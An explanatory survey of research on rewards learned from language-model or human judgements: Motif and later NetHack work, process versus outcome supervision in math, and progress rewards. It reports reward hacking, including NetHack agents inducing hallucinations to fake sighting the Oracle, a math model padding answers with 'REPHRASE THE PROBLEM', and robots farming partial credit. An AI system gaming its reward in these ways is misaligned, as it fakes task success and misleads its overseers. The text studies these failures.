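RePO beat DPO in all four comparisons, but KTO, which doesn't use regret, beat RePO in three of them. Kim and colleagues motivate RePO by saying that people imagine how unfinished work will turn out, but their experiments don't test whether people do this. The general preferences came from a synthetic dataset, and in mathematics the preferred answer was whichever one was correct.

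## NetHack agents trained on a language model's preferences

The labellers in the Atari experiments answered a few thousand queries per game. A language model can compare hundreds of thousands of events, and it has already learned from much of what people have written about popular games. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) used a language model's preferences to train agents to play NetHack, a 1987 game in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon, fights monsters and tries to bring back an amulet from the lowest level. Agents trained only on these preferences ended up with higher game scores than agents trained on the score itself. This early result was obtained with Llama 2, and later work has narrowed the conclusions it supports.

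### Comparing one-line messages

NetHack shows a short text message on 10 to 20% of its screens, such as "You kill the newt!" or "The door opens." The researchers collected messages from agents learning to maximise the score, then gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 about 500,000 pairs of them. For each pair, they prompted the model to recall the goal of NetHack, analyse both messages and choose the one more likely to lead to progress, or neither. The prompt also included a hint to prefer agents that maximise the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down stairs.

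A network then learned to predict these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, and its output served as a reward. The agents trained with PPO, either on this learned reward alone or on a weighted sum of it and the true reward.

The reward network's only input is the message, so it would give the hundredth message about a newt the same reward as the first. Klissarov and colleagues therefore divided each reward by the cube of the number of times the message had appeared in the episode, and ignored rewards below the median. A message's second appearance gets an eighth of the first's reward, and its third gets a twenty-seventh. In the corridor with a bonus of 1 per step forward, this rule would cut the total bonus for endless pacing from about 50 to about 1.2, making walking to the goal the best policy again.

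The rule doesn't make the reward potential-based, because an agent can still gain by seeking out many different messages. But the method failed without the rule. The language model favoured picking up and using weapons and armour, which the agent's limited set of actions did not allow, and the agent looped endlessly trying to do so. These loops resemble the reward pits that human labellers created in the 2018 Atari experiments.

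### Outscoring agents trained on the score

Over ten runs, agents trained on both rewards scored highest on average, followed by those trained on the learned reward alone and then those trained on the score alone. NetHack awards points fairly often, unlike Enduro, so even the agents trained on the score alone had rewards to learn from.

Klissarov and colleagues explain the result partly by which messages the language model preferred, including those for opening a door, finding a hidden passage and moving a boulder out of the way. Opening a door is useful because of what is behind it, so rewarding the agent for opening it gives a signal before the later gain, and the agent doesn't have to discover the connection itself. The researchers therefore compare the learned reward to a value function. Rewarding value directly can make an agent linger in high-value states, but the rule for repeated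 messages probably limited this here.

Agents trained on the score hurried down the dungeon, because new levels brought points and gold, and met monsters they were too weak to fight. Those trained on the learned reward killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. Agents trained on both rewards used the same fighting skills to go deeper, and collected more gold and points in a shorter life. Hurrying led to a lower score, so the learned reward helped agents find a higher-scoring strategy that they had missed when trained on the score alone.

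The learned reward did, however, favour a different way of treating the pet that the player starts with. Killing the pet earns points and stops it from killing monsters that would have earned the player points. Agents trained on the score killed their pet in 99.4% of episodes, while agents trained on the learned reward did so in 33.4%, with large differences between runs. Llama 2 had ranked messages about hurting the pet among the worst.

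The researchers also tried several bonuses for novelty, and a version that gave every message the same reward. None of these came close to the reward learned from the language model's preferences, so the model's choices contributed more than general curiosity. As with the Ant robot, there was no comparison with a shaped reward written by a person, though a programmer could have directly rewarded the three things named in the prompt's hint. Agents trained on the learned reward still did well without the hint, but adding it raised their scores significantly.

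### Hallucinating the Oracle

A harder task gave a reward of 50 for reaching the Oracle, a character several levels down, and no other reward. Agents trained on either this reward or the learned reward alone never found the Oracle. Agents trained on the sum of the two rewards succeeded about 30% of the time, yet they almost never left the first level.

The program that gives the reward checks only whether the Oracle's symbol is next to the agent's symbol on the screen. D'Oro's post *wireheading and misalignment by composition on nethack* describes how the agents exploited this:

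1. The agent runs in circles on the first level and survives for thousands of steps, until a monster called a yellow mold appears.
2. It kills the mold and eats the corpse, which makes it hallucinate.
3. During the hallucination, every monster appears on the screen as a random monster or character from elsewhere in the game.
4. The agent lets a monster approach and, unusually, doesn't attack it, even if the monster attacks first.
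5. If the agent survives for long enough, the monster may take on the appearance of the Oracle, and the program records a success.

Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, in which two rewards lead to acceptable behaviour separately but unwanted behaviour when added together. D'Oro suspects it could also affect chatbots, since developers often train them on a combination of rewards.

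The task reward was faulty from the start, although the term suggests that the fault lies in combining the two rewards. An agent trained on the task reward alone behaved harmlessly only because it learned nothing. The learned reward taught the agent to fight and survive, and these skills let it exploit the loophole. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising behaviour by AI systems, notes that earlier algorithms had not found this trick and warns that a more capable search may expose flaws that weaker ones missed. On this account, any guidance that made the agent competent could have had the same effect, even a potential-based bonus.

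Once an agent had found the trick, training strongly reinforced it, because the task reward had a weight of 10 in the sum of the two rewards and the learned reward had a weight of 0.1. One sighting of the Oracle therefore outweighed a long series of rewarded messages. The researchers then changed the task so that sightings during a hallucination didn't count. Agents trained on the sum still found the real Oracle, though less often, so the learned reward also helped with the task as its designers intended it.

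### How the prompt changed the agent's play

The hallucination trick also depended on the wording of the prompt. In a second version, the researchers asked for nearly the same thing but called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked which one showed improvement towards the goal, and told the model to comment on its uncertainty. With this prompt, the agents went down the dungeon and looked for the Oracle.

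| Training reward | Behaviour in the Oracle task |
| --- | --- |
| Task reward alone | learns nothing |
| Learned reward alone | plays cautiously, never finds the Oracle |
| Both, original prompt | hallucinates the Oracle |
| Both, reworded prompt | goes down to find the real Oracle |
| Both, original prompt, hallucinations don't count | finds the real Oracle, but less often |

When the task was to maximise the score, the two prompts led to similar results. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that many styles of play can earn a good score, while the Oracle task defines success narrowly. A small change in preferences can then determine which solution the agent finds first. An engineer reading the two prompts could not have predicted which one would lead to the trick.

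Deliberate changes to the prompt had more predictable effects. The researchers trained three agents using prompts that told the language model to prefer gold, descent or combat, and compared each with an agent whose prompt had no such instruction. The gold agent collected 106% more gold, the descent agent descended 17% further and the combat agent killed 150% more monsters. The combat prompt also reversed the model's preferences about the pet, and it ranked messages about attacking the little dog higher.

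Some of the language model's preferences did not come from any instruction. It tended to favour longer messages, regardless of content. In one comparison, it chose a message about a staircase leading up because a staircase suggested "the possibility of descending deeper into the dungeon". An agent trained on such choices learns the model's mistakes along with its knowledge of the game, just as the Pong agent learned its labellers' preference for hitting the ball.

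### Simpler judges and longer training

Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* that Motif relied on the score even in tasks meant to exclude it, because its messages came from agents that had trained on the score for a billion steps. A new environment may have no such score. Their system, ONI, has a language model label the agent's own messages as helpful or unhelpful while the agent trains. ONI matched Motif on every task except finding the Oracle, where it still did well.

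Zheng and colleagues' results also suggest that much of the benefit required little knowledge of NetHack. A version of ONI that stored the labels in a table, and gave no reward for unlabelled messages, did nearly as well as one that trained a network to generalise from them. Another reward used no language model during training. It measured how similar a message's words were to those of a written goal, and reduced the reward for repeats as Motif does. Agents trained on it matched or came close to Motif and ONI, but without the reduction for repeats they never succeeded in the three tasks where this was tested.

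Word similarity failed when the goal required understanding a sentence. "Collect gold but do not kill monsters" and the reverse instruction contain almost the same words, so rewards based on word similarity produced nearly identical agents. ONI's agents behaved differently under the two instructions. A capable judge may therefore matter more for specifying what the agent should do than for helping it through the early levels. In 2023, larger versions of Llama 2 made better judges, but Zheng and colleagues found no significant difference between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of the newer Llama 3.1.

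*MaestroMotif* (Klissarov and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model's feedback to build a separate reward for each skill, then has the model write code that combines the skills. It outperformed existing methods on complex NetHack tasks.

Agents have also become much better without a language model. Zheng and colleagues trained theirs for 2 billion steps. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2025) used 30 billion, with a controller that switches between several rewards during play. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026) used 40 billion and let the controller mix the rewards. People wrote these rewards by hand, for things such as eating, gaining experience and going back up a level. The resulting agents often reached the real Oracle, which ordinary PPO agents rarely did even with that much training.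 This shows that the agents Motif outscored in 2023 were a weak standard, but not which rewards are better, because the experiments didn't include Motif and gave agents a wider choice of actions.

The score is also a weak measure of progress. An agent can keep raising it by staying on the first level and killing weak monsters as they appear, which is why Matthews and colleagues trained their agents to explore new parts of the map. Agents trained on Motif's reward alone got their scores by surviving a long time and killing many monsters, so a higher score doesn't show that they were closer to winning. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) uses a measure of progress based on human games for the same reason.

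### Other games and robots

Motif's central result, that a language model's preferences alone can train a better agent than the true reward, has found little support outside NetHack. *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) tried Motif on agents that must build a model of a changing environment. The reward network predicted the language model's preferences correctly in 50.2% of new comparisons, no better than chance, so it gave the agents nothing to learn from. The language model had misinterpreted the task as going to a particular place. In NetHack, a message about killing a monster or finding a passage is a sign of progress toward almost any goal, but other environments may not provide such clues.

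Adding a language model's guidance to other rewards has worked better, mostly in small tests. In a game where the agent has to find a key and open a door, *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that agents learned faster with a language model's reward and a novelty bonus than with the bonus alone, but ran each version only three times. Language models can also design the shaping rewards instead of judging events. In *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (2025), a model revised its shaping rewards after seeing how well the agent had done, and the rewards improved substantially over several rounds. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a program checks a short training run for signs of failure before the language model revises its reward. None of these papers tests whether the guidance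 would beat a well-designed potential.

Robotics is a harder test when a vision-language model, which judges images or video, supplies the only reward. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a model with a generic prompt judged a robot on a nut-assembly task and often reported success too early. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. *RoboReward* (2026) found similar mistakes in Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics. It gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel it was supposed to put it on, and two out of five to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed.

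*SOLE-R1* (2026) found that when general models such as GPT-5 and Gemini provide the reward, robots fail mainly by reward hacking. These models repeatedly gave moderate scores for being close to an object or lined up with it, which a robot can collect without finishing the task. The paper's own model was better at recognising unfinished tasks, and its failures were more often due to rewards that were too flat or noisy for the robot to learn from.

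## Grading mathematical solutions by step or by final answer

Vision models that judged robots often gave partial credit for almost finishing a task. In school mathematics, a program can check the final answer, so nobody needs such a model to judge whether a solution succeeded. Researchers have still paid people to grade solutions line by line, hoping this would teach language models more than grading only the final answer would. DeepMind tested the idea in 2022, and OpenAI tested it in 2023.

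### A right answer from a wrong step

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a problem about Tyrion, who goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. One of the studied language models multiplied 3 by 2 to get 6 masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and got the correct answer, 12.

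Outcome supervision grades only the final answer, so this solution passes. Process supervision grades every step, and the second step fails. Either kind of grade can train a reward model, which here is a language model that scores solutions. Uesato and colleagues trained theirs to predict a label after each step:

| Step | Outcome label | Process label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day | correct | correct |
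| "2 days in a day", so 6 × 2 = 12 | correct | incorrect |
| Final answer: 12 | correct | incorrect |

Outcome supervision labels every step correct if the final answer is correct, and incorrect otherwise. Process supervision labels steps correct until the first major mistake, then labels that step and all later ones incorrect. A major mistake is a step that states something false or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer.

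A reward model trained on outcome labels therefore learns how likely a solution is to end in the right answer. For an unfinished solution, this probability is its value, in the same sense that a square in the corridor has a value. A model trained on process labels (a process reward model) learns whether every step so far is correct.

Someone who only needs the final answer can treat step grades as guidance towards more right answers. A teacher who wants to show the solution to a pupil also needs the steps to be right, so correct steps are part of the teacher's goal. Uesato and colleagues measured the correctness of both the final answers and the steps.

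### Grade-school problems

The experiments used GSM8K, a collection of math word problems for schoolchildren, and a language model with 70 billion parameters. In the version that relied most on outcomes, the model was given five worked examples, attempted each training problem 96 times and trained on its solutions that reached the right answer. It repeated this for several rounds. In the version that relied most on process, the model learned to imitate solutions written by people. The outcome-based version needs a label of one to four tokens (words or parts of words) per problem, while the process-based version needs hundreds of tokens.

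The researchers then used reward models to choose among 96 solutions to each test problem. The outcome reward model needed no further human work, because a program could check the answers. For the process reward model, annotators found the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels. Because this dataset was small, the researchers started training from the outcome model, so the process reward model learned from both kinds of feedback.

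| What the model learned from | How it chose a solution | Wrong final answer | Wrong step despite right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final answers | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
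| Outcome reward model's scores | outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions, then outcome reward model's scores | outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then process reward model's scores | process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Grading only final answers produced nearly as many correct final answers as grading steps, but the reasoning was less sound. The figures in the last column are noisy because annotators checked 200 right-answer solutions from each model and often disagreed about them. The 19.8% is an average. It would be 7.9% if a mistake counted only when both annotators saw it, and 31.7% if one annotator was enough.

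The step labels made little difference. When the same model wrote the solutions, replacing the outcome reward model with the process reward model lowered both error rates by less than one percentage point. Uesato and colleagues found a likely reason in the outcome reward model's predictions, which matched the step labels 85% of the time but the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time.

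Some of that gap is expected, because nobody can foresee a later mistake from the early steps of a solution. But the same pattern appeared at the last step, when no later mistakes were possible. The researchers suspect that the model learned to check steps because recognising a bad step is easier for a language model than working out the answer independently. They warn against generalising from this, since a wrong step in arithmetic seldom leads to the right answer, whereas an assistant that manipulates its users may well get higher satisfaction ratings.

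### 800,000 step labels

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model (GPT-4, before any training on human feedback), harder problems from the MATH competition dataset, and far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. To make good use of the labellers' time, the researchers mostly showed them solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. Labellers gave each step one of three labels, and in the main phase they stopped at the first negative one:

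- **Positive:** the step is correct, reasonable, easy to check and makes progress towards the solution.
- **Neutral:** the step meets the same standards but makes no progress.
- **Negative:** anything else.

"Anything else" includes some correct steps, because the instructions told labellers to reject any step they would need pen and paper to check. The labels therefore reward steps for being easy to check as well as for being correct.

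The researchers tried to keep labellers from imposing their own route to the answer by giving them the final answer but no reference solution. The DeepMind annotators had seen a reference solution, and when Uesato and colleagues asked them to rewrite faulty steps, some rewrites stayed close to it even though the model had been following a different, valid approach.

For the main test, a fixed model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. A reward model chose one solution per problem, and a program checked that solution's final answer. The process reward model chose a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems. It did better than the outcome reward model and majority voting at every number of solutions per problem, and its lead grew as that number increased. On 234 questions from recent exams, with 100 solutions to each, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome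 reward model and 61.3% for majority voting.

These reward models had been trained on different solutions, and the outcome model's training set was about ten times larger. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison on smaller models, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. They trained three reward models on the same solutions. The first used a label for each step, the second used a single label for whether the large model accepted every step, and the third used only a check of the final answer. Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size. The single label from the large model gave better results than the answer check because the large model could reject solutions like the one about the masks.

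The labels in this experiment were synthetic, so the results are evidence that knowing where an error is helps, whether or not a human finds it. Most solutions to hard problems contain an error, so learning only that another solution is wrong provides little information.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Lightman and colleagues point out that a little process supervision and a lot of outcome supervision gave similar results in their data, much as DeepMind had found. Process supervision gave better results only when there were many step labels.

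### Correct steps that lead nowhere

A step can be correct without being useful, and the neutral category exists because language models produce many such steps. The instructions use the example of finding the last digit of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Writing out 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on is good at first because it helps the reader spot the repeating pattern in the last digits. It becomes stalling somewhere between the sixth and the tenth power, and labellers had to decide for themselves where to start marking steps neutral.

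A positive label doesn't guarantee that a step is useful either. The instructions allowed labellers to approve an attempt that led to a dead end if a smart person might have tried it and the failure wasn't immediately obvious. The researchers chose this rule because they wanted models to learn to recover from failed attempts.

An early phase of the project hints at what can happen when approval of single steps determines how a solution continues. Labellers graded several candidates for the next step, and the solution continued from a positive one, or from a neutral one if none were positive. Lightman and colleagues report that solutions often got stuck in "endless sequences of neutral steps" that were reasonable but made almost no progress. The model had not been trained to get approval, but it tended to write such steps, and the procedure accepted them.

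In the main test, counting neutral steps as good gave 78.2%, only slightly more than the 77.4% from counting them as bad. Every candidate was already a finished solution, so a neutral step could add an unnecessary line but couldn't stop the solution from reaching its answer.

### Choosing a solution and training on its score

Lightman and colleagues tested only this kind of selection. They did not train the model that wrote the solutions on the reward model's scores, and they say they left reinforcement learning for later work. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), is easy to misread on this point because it describes a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning". The 78.2% result shows that step labels can train a good judge of finished solutions, but not that the judge's scores are a good reward to maximise.

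Using step scores as rewards calls for caution, partly because of how the scores are combined. The reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and solutions are ranked by the product of these probabilities. If every step gets 0.98, a solution of 10 steps scores 0.82 and one of 30 steps scores 0.55, so padding a solution lowers its rank. If a developer instead added up the same probabilities as rewards, the short solution would earn 9.8 and the padded one 29.4. A model could then raise its reward by writing true but pointless steps, as the agent in the corridor did by pacing.

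Uesato and colleagues did train on step scores, but in a way that gave the model no incentive to prolong a solution. At each step the model wrote 96 candidates, kept the one with the highest score and continued from there. It later trained on the finished solutions. Each step counted as a separate episode, so the model was a myopic learner in the sense of the earlier experiments with praise. This method did no better than training on the outcome reward model's scores.

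The other reason is that every scorer makes mistakes. In one of Lightman and colleagues' examples, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob then moves a random ball back, and the problem asks for the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The model's solution didn't account for Bob having two balls of the colour Alice moved, so its answer was half the correct one. The reward model accepted the faulty step. When people use the reward model only to select solutions, an error like this means they get one problem wrong, but in training the model would be rewarded for the faulty step and learn to make it more often.

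Choosing from 1,860 solutions tests a scorer to some extent, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the scorer rates highly. On the easiest problems, the outcome reward model got slightly worse as the pool grew, while the process reward model did not. This is encouraging, but the solutions came from a model that had never adapted to the scorer. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that models trained directly on process scores can learn to exploit the scorer's flaws.

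### The safety argument

Both teams also saw process supervision as a safety measure. Lightman and colleagues argue that it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, whereas a good outcome is only a proxy for good behaviour, and a model may reach it in a bad way. They note that safer methods can sometimes make AI systems perform worse, an effect known as an alignment tax. In their experiments the safer method also got more answers right, so they call the tax negative.

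Uesato and colleagues make a more specific argument about tampering. An assistant rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction could gain by nudging them towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. If people instead grade each action on its own merits, a later change in their preferences does not affect the reward for the action that caused it, so training does not encourage the nudge. Later proposals to train systems on an evaluator's approval of each action develop the same idea.

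The experiments only partly support this case. Lightman and colleagues graded the selected solutions by final answer alone, so they did not measure whether the reasoning had improved. Uesato and colleagues did measure reasoning, and found that an outcome reward model achieved most of the improvement. OpenAI limited its claim of a negative tax to mathematics.

Step grades also depend on what the grader can follow. DeepMind's researchers give the example of computer chip layout. A program can measure the power a chip consumes and optimise for it, but grading each design decision takes detailed expert knowledge. Rejecting steps that are hard to check keeps the reasoning readable but discourages methods that people don't yet understand. A grader who knows the right answer may also approve any step that seems to lead to it, which turns step grading into outcome grading.

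A deeper problem, which Uesato and colleagues acknowledge, is that the written steps may not describe the computation that produced the answer. A model can write steps that people endorse but reach its answer in some other way.

### Whether outcome data could do as well

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that under certain conditions outcome supervision is only a little harder to learn from than supervision of each step, even though a total doesn't reveal which steps contributed to it. A learner can fit a reward for every step so that the rewards along each path add up to the observed total, and then train on these fitted rewards as if someone had supplied them.

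This works because different paths can pass through the same point. Suppose two first legs of a journey, A and B, lead to the same junction, and two second legs lead on from it. The totals are 3 and 4 for journeys that start with A, and 5 and 6 for those that start with B. B must be worth 2 more than A, even though nobody graded the legs separately. The totals don't determine how much of the reward belongs before the junction and how much after it, but moving reward across the junction doesn't change any policy's total.

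The theorem has several conditions:

- The outcome is the sum of the true rewards for the steps.
- The true step reward is among the functions that the learner can fit.
- Someone collected the data in advance, and it covers every combination of state and action that the policies under comparison are likely to meet.
- The learner may need more data for longer tasks. The bound allows the amount to grow with the cube of the number of steps.

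Coverage is the difficult condition for language models. Their state is usually all the text so far, so two solutions that start differently never reach the same state. In discussing direct preference optimisation, Jia and colleagues concede that the data must then cover whole solutions, which can require exponentially more data. The theorem is stronger for robots, which can reach the same position by many routes.

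The theorem also concerns only success as the outcome measures it. If the outcome is the final answer, the mask solution earns full marks, and no amount of outcome data would change that. The theorem therefore doesn't address the teacher's reason for wanting step labels, which is that the steps matter in themselves.

A second result concerns rewards that researchers derive from outcomes by letting a model finish a partial solution many times. The advantage of a step is the expected return after it minus the expected return before it. Jia and colleagues proved, as Marklund and Van Roy had also shown, that the advantage under any fixed policy is a valid reward. The expected return after the step is not always valid on its own. Jia and colleagues constructed a task in which the best policy under that reward falls short of the optimum by at least a third of the reward scale. Using it is similar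 to rewarding the corridor agent for the value of the square it stands on.

### How reliable step labels are

Most automatic step labels come from this kind of completion. A model finishes a solution several times from a given step, and if any attempt reaches the right answer, the step counts as correct. Researchers call this Monte Carlo estimation. *SCAN* (2025) points out that the labels measure whether that model can still reach the answer, not whether the step is correct. In the mask problem, almost any model that continued after "2 days in a day, so 12" would answer 12, so the false statement would be labeled correct.

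*Beyond the First Error* (2025) describes two kinds of labeling error. A correct step is labeled incorrect when the completing model is too weak to finish the problem, and an incorrect step is labeled correct when the model repairs the mistake. The second kind has become more important because newer reasoning models often correct themselves. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) treats this error as a systematic bias and tries to remove it.

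Some of the confusion is about what counts as a correct step. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) observed that earlier work had never formally defined this. It proposed that a step is correct if at least one correct solution contains it, and that a solution with an incorrect step always ends in a wrong answer. The mask solution has no incorrect steps by that definition.

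Solutions that reach the right answer often contain wrong steps, especially on hard problems. *ProcessBench* (2024), a benchmark for finding the first wrong step in a solution, reports that annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% of the right-answer solutions in its easiest set and 51.8% in its hardest. DeepMind's finding that an outcome reward model comes to agree with step labels may therefore hold only for easy problems.

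People also disagree about steps. Uesato and colleagues' annotators agreed on where the first mistake was in 92% of the training solutions. For solutions with the right answer, they agreed 87% of the time on whether the reasoning was sound, but most of these solutions are sound, so two annotators would often agree by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only 0.34, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. In *ProcessBench*, the first three annotators all agreed on 95.9% of solutions in one group but just 47.8% in another. *LSR-Ben* (2026) extended the exercise to logic and science. After its researchers discarded about 15% of the data, one of the three annotators still dissented on 7.9% to 28.0% of the remaining solutions, depending on the subject.

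Such noise matters for training. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) flipped some of the labels in PRM800K and found that a standard process reward model was highly sensitive to the errors. A model that wrote out its verification before judging was more robust in mathematics, but had trouble with longer solutions in other fields.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compared three sources of labels for training process reward models: completions, a language model acting as judge, and the people who labelled PRM800K. The error-finding score below combines accuracy on solutions that contain an error with accuracy on solutions that don't.

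| Source of step labels | Training samples | Finding the first error (*ProcessBench*) | Right answers when choosing from 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completions, existing dataset | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Completions, new dataset | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The reward model trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, despite having the fewest samples. Its training solutions, from PRM800K, also differed from the others, so the labels may not fully explain the result. The judge and the new completions were used to label the same solutions, and their labels agreed on the location of the error in only about 40% of cases. Training on just the cases where they agreed produced a reward model about as good at finding errors as training on all the judge's labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning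 State Propagation* (2026) likewise found that a model trained on automatic pseudo-labels was very poor at locating errors, and that step annotations remain important for doing so.

The last column barely changes, and a simple majority vote scored 66.2%, higher than all four reward models. Zhang and colleagues explain that grading the chosen solution by its final answer rewards a scorer for giving high scores to flawed solutions that happen to end correctly. A stricter scorer rejects the mask solution and may lose a point for it. Lightman and colleagues had judged their reward models by this kind of test, which measures how well step labels help to find right answers but can miss how well they identify sound reasoning.

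## Step rewards in reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning

Lightman and colleagues used step scores only to choose among finished solutions. In reinforcement learning, the model that writes the solutions is trained to earn more reward, so exactly what the developer rewards in a step matters much more.

### Paying for correctness or for progress

Suppose a problem asks in how many ways a club of 25 members can choose a committee of four. A model restates the problem, picks the formula for combinations, puts in the numbers and gives the right answer, 12,650. One developer might pay each step the estimated probability that it is correct. Another might pay for progress, meaning the change a step makes in the chance of reaching the right answer. With invented figures, and a chance of 0.40 before the first step, the payments are:

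| Step | Payment for correctness | Chance of success afterwards | Payment for progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restate the problem | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Pick the formula | 0.95 | 0.80 | +0.40 |
| Put in the numbers | 0.95 | 0.90 | +0.10 |
| Answer 12,650 | 0.97 | 1.00 | +0.10 |
| Total | 3.85 | | +0.60 |

Now suppose the model takes the same first three steps but answers 104,005. If the scorer gives the wrong answer 0.10, the correctness rewards add up to 2.98, less than for the right solution. But restating the problem once more adds 0.98, raising the wrong solution's total to 3.96. With progress rewards, restating the problem adds nothing, however often the model does it, and the wrong answer lowers the total by 0.90, to −0.40.

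In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue for rewarding steps for progress towards a correct final answer. They treat step rewards purely as guidance towards that answer, because a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find it.

The answer 104,005 comes from one of their failed experiments, in which they rewarded each step for the chance of success after it instead of for how much the step changed that chance. The model learned to open its answers with the words "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". That step achieved nothing, but it earned a positive reward because a solver could still succeed from there. Several training runs ended in similar behaviour. The reward for the corridor agent that paces beside the goal has the same fault.

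### A separate prover

The chance that a partial solution leads to a correct answer depends on which policy finishes it. Setlur and colleagues use a second policy, called the prover. They use Monte Carlo estimation to measure the prover's chance of success after each step, and reward the step with the prover's advantage, which is how much the step changes that chance.

The model in training can't usefully serve as its own prover. Standard algorithms already compute the model's own advantages from the final outcome, so adding them as step rewards leads to the same updates. Very strong and very weak provers don't help either. A very strong prover solves the problem from almost any point, even after a useless step, and a very weak one almost always fails, so in both cases a step barely changes the prover's chance of success, and good and useless steps get similar rewards.

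Suppose the model has a 10% chance of success after step A and a 30% chance after step B. A prover that makes K attempts, and succeeds if any of them is right, has a chance of 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, where p is the chance for one attempt:

| Prover | Chance after A | Chance after B | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 attempt | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 attempts | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 32 attempts | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

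When Setlur and colleagues used progress scores to guide a search for solutions, a prover with four attempts did better than one with two or 32. They also proved a lower bound on how much one update improves the model. The bound rises as the prover's advantages vary more between the steps the model might take, and falls if the prover ranks those steps very differently from the model. A prover can meet both conditions for a high bound even if it is weaker than the model it helps.

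In the main test, the researchers trained two of Google's Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on the MATH competition problems. A separate network learned to predict the prover's chances of success from more than 300,000 partial solutions. Compared with the outcome reward alone, adding the network's progress scores raised test accuracy by more than 7% and made training about six times as fast. Earlier attempts to use automatic step scores as rewards had gained 1 to 2%. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both models, even though both surpassed it within a few updates.

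The speed comparison is in training iterations, so it excludes the work of building the network, which needed about 20 completions for each partial solution. The researchers graded only final answers, so the experiment is evidence that progress rewards improve accuracy, but not that they improve the reasoning.

### Why progress payments cancel

Write V₀ for the prover's chance of success before the first step, V₁ for its chance after that step, and so on. The four payments in the committee problem run from V₁ − V₀ to V₄ − V₃, and the terms in the middle cancel as they do in potential-based shaping, which leaves V₄ − V₀. After the final answer the prover has nothing left to do, so V₄ is the outcome itself, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

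total progress payment = outcome − V₀

The potential is the prover's chance of success, with no discounting. V₀ depends on the problem and the prover, but not on anything the model writes. The goal in the corridor had a potential of zero, but V₄ depends on the outcome, so the total still does too.

If a developer adds the progress rewards, weighted by α, to the outcome reward, a solution's total reward is (1 + α) × outcome − α × V₀. Setlur and colleagues used α = 5 for the smaller model. With that weight, the total reward on the committee problem would be 4 for a right answer and −2 for a wrong one. Using a different prover would raise or lower both totals by the same amount, so the difference would still be 6.

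The step rewards cancel exactly, because once the model has chosen a step, even at random, the next state is always the old text plus that step. If a step triggered a web search with unpredictable results, the advantage would exclude the effect of chance in those results, and the step rewards would cancel only on average.

If a learner maximises the total reward, no prover can make a wrong answer receive more reward than a right one, but the choice of prover also makes little difference to what the learner learns. At any point, the remaining step rewards add up to the outcome minus the prover's current chance of success, which the next step can't change. A learner that credits each step with all the rewards that follow it therefore gets the same updates on average as from the outcome alone, only larger.

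Setlur and colleagues' algorithm credits a step with the model's own chance of final success plus α times that step's progress reward, ignoring the progress rewards for later steps. Choosing the right formula earns a progress reward of 0.40 even in an attempt that ends in the wrong answer, 104,005, whereas an outcome reward penalizes every step of a failed attempt equally. The researchers think this is why their models explored more widely. When combined with a search guided by progress scores, the trained models solved problems that the original models had failed to solve in 256 attempts.

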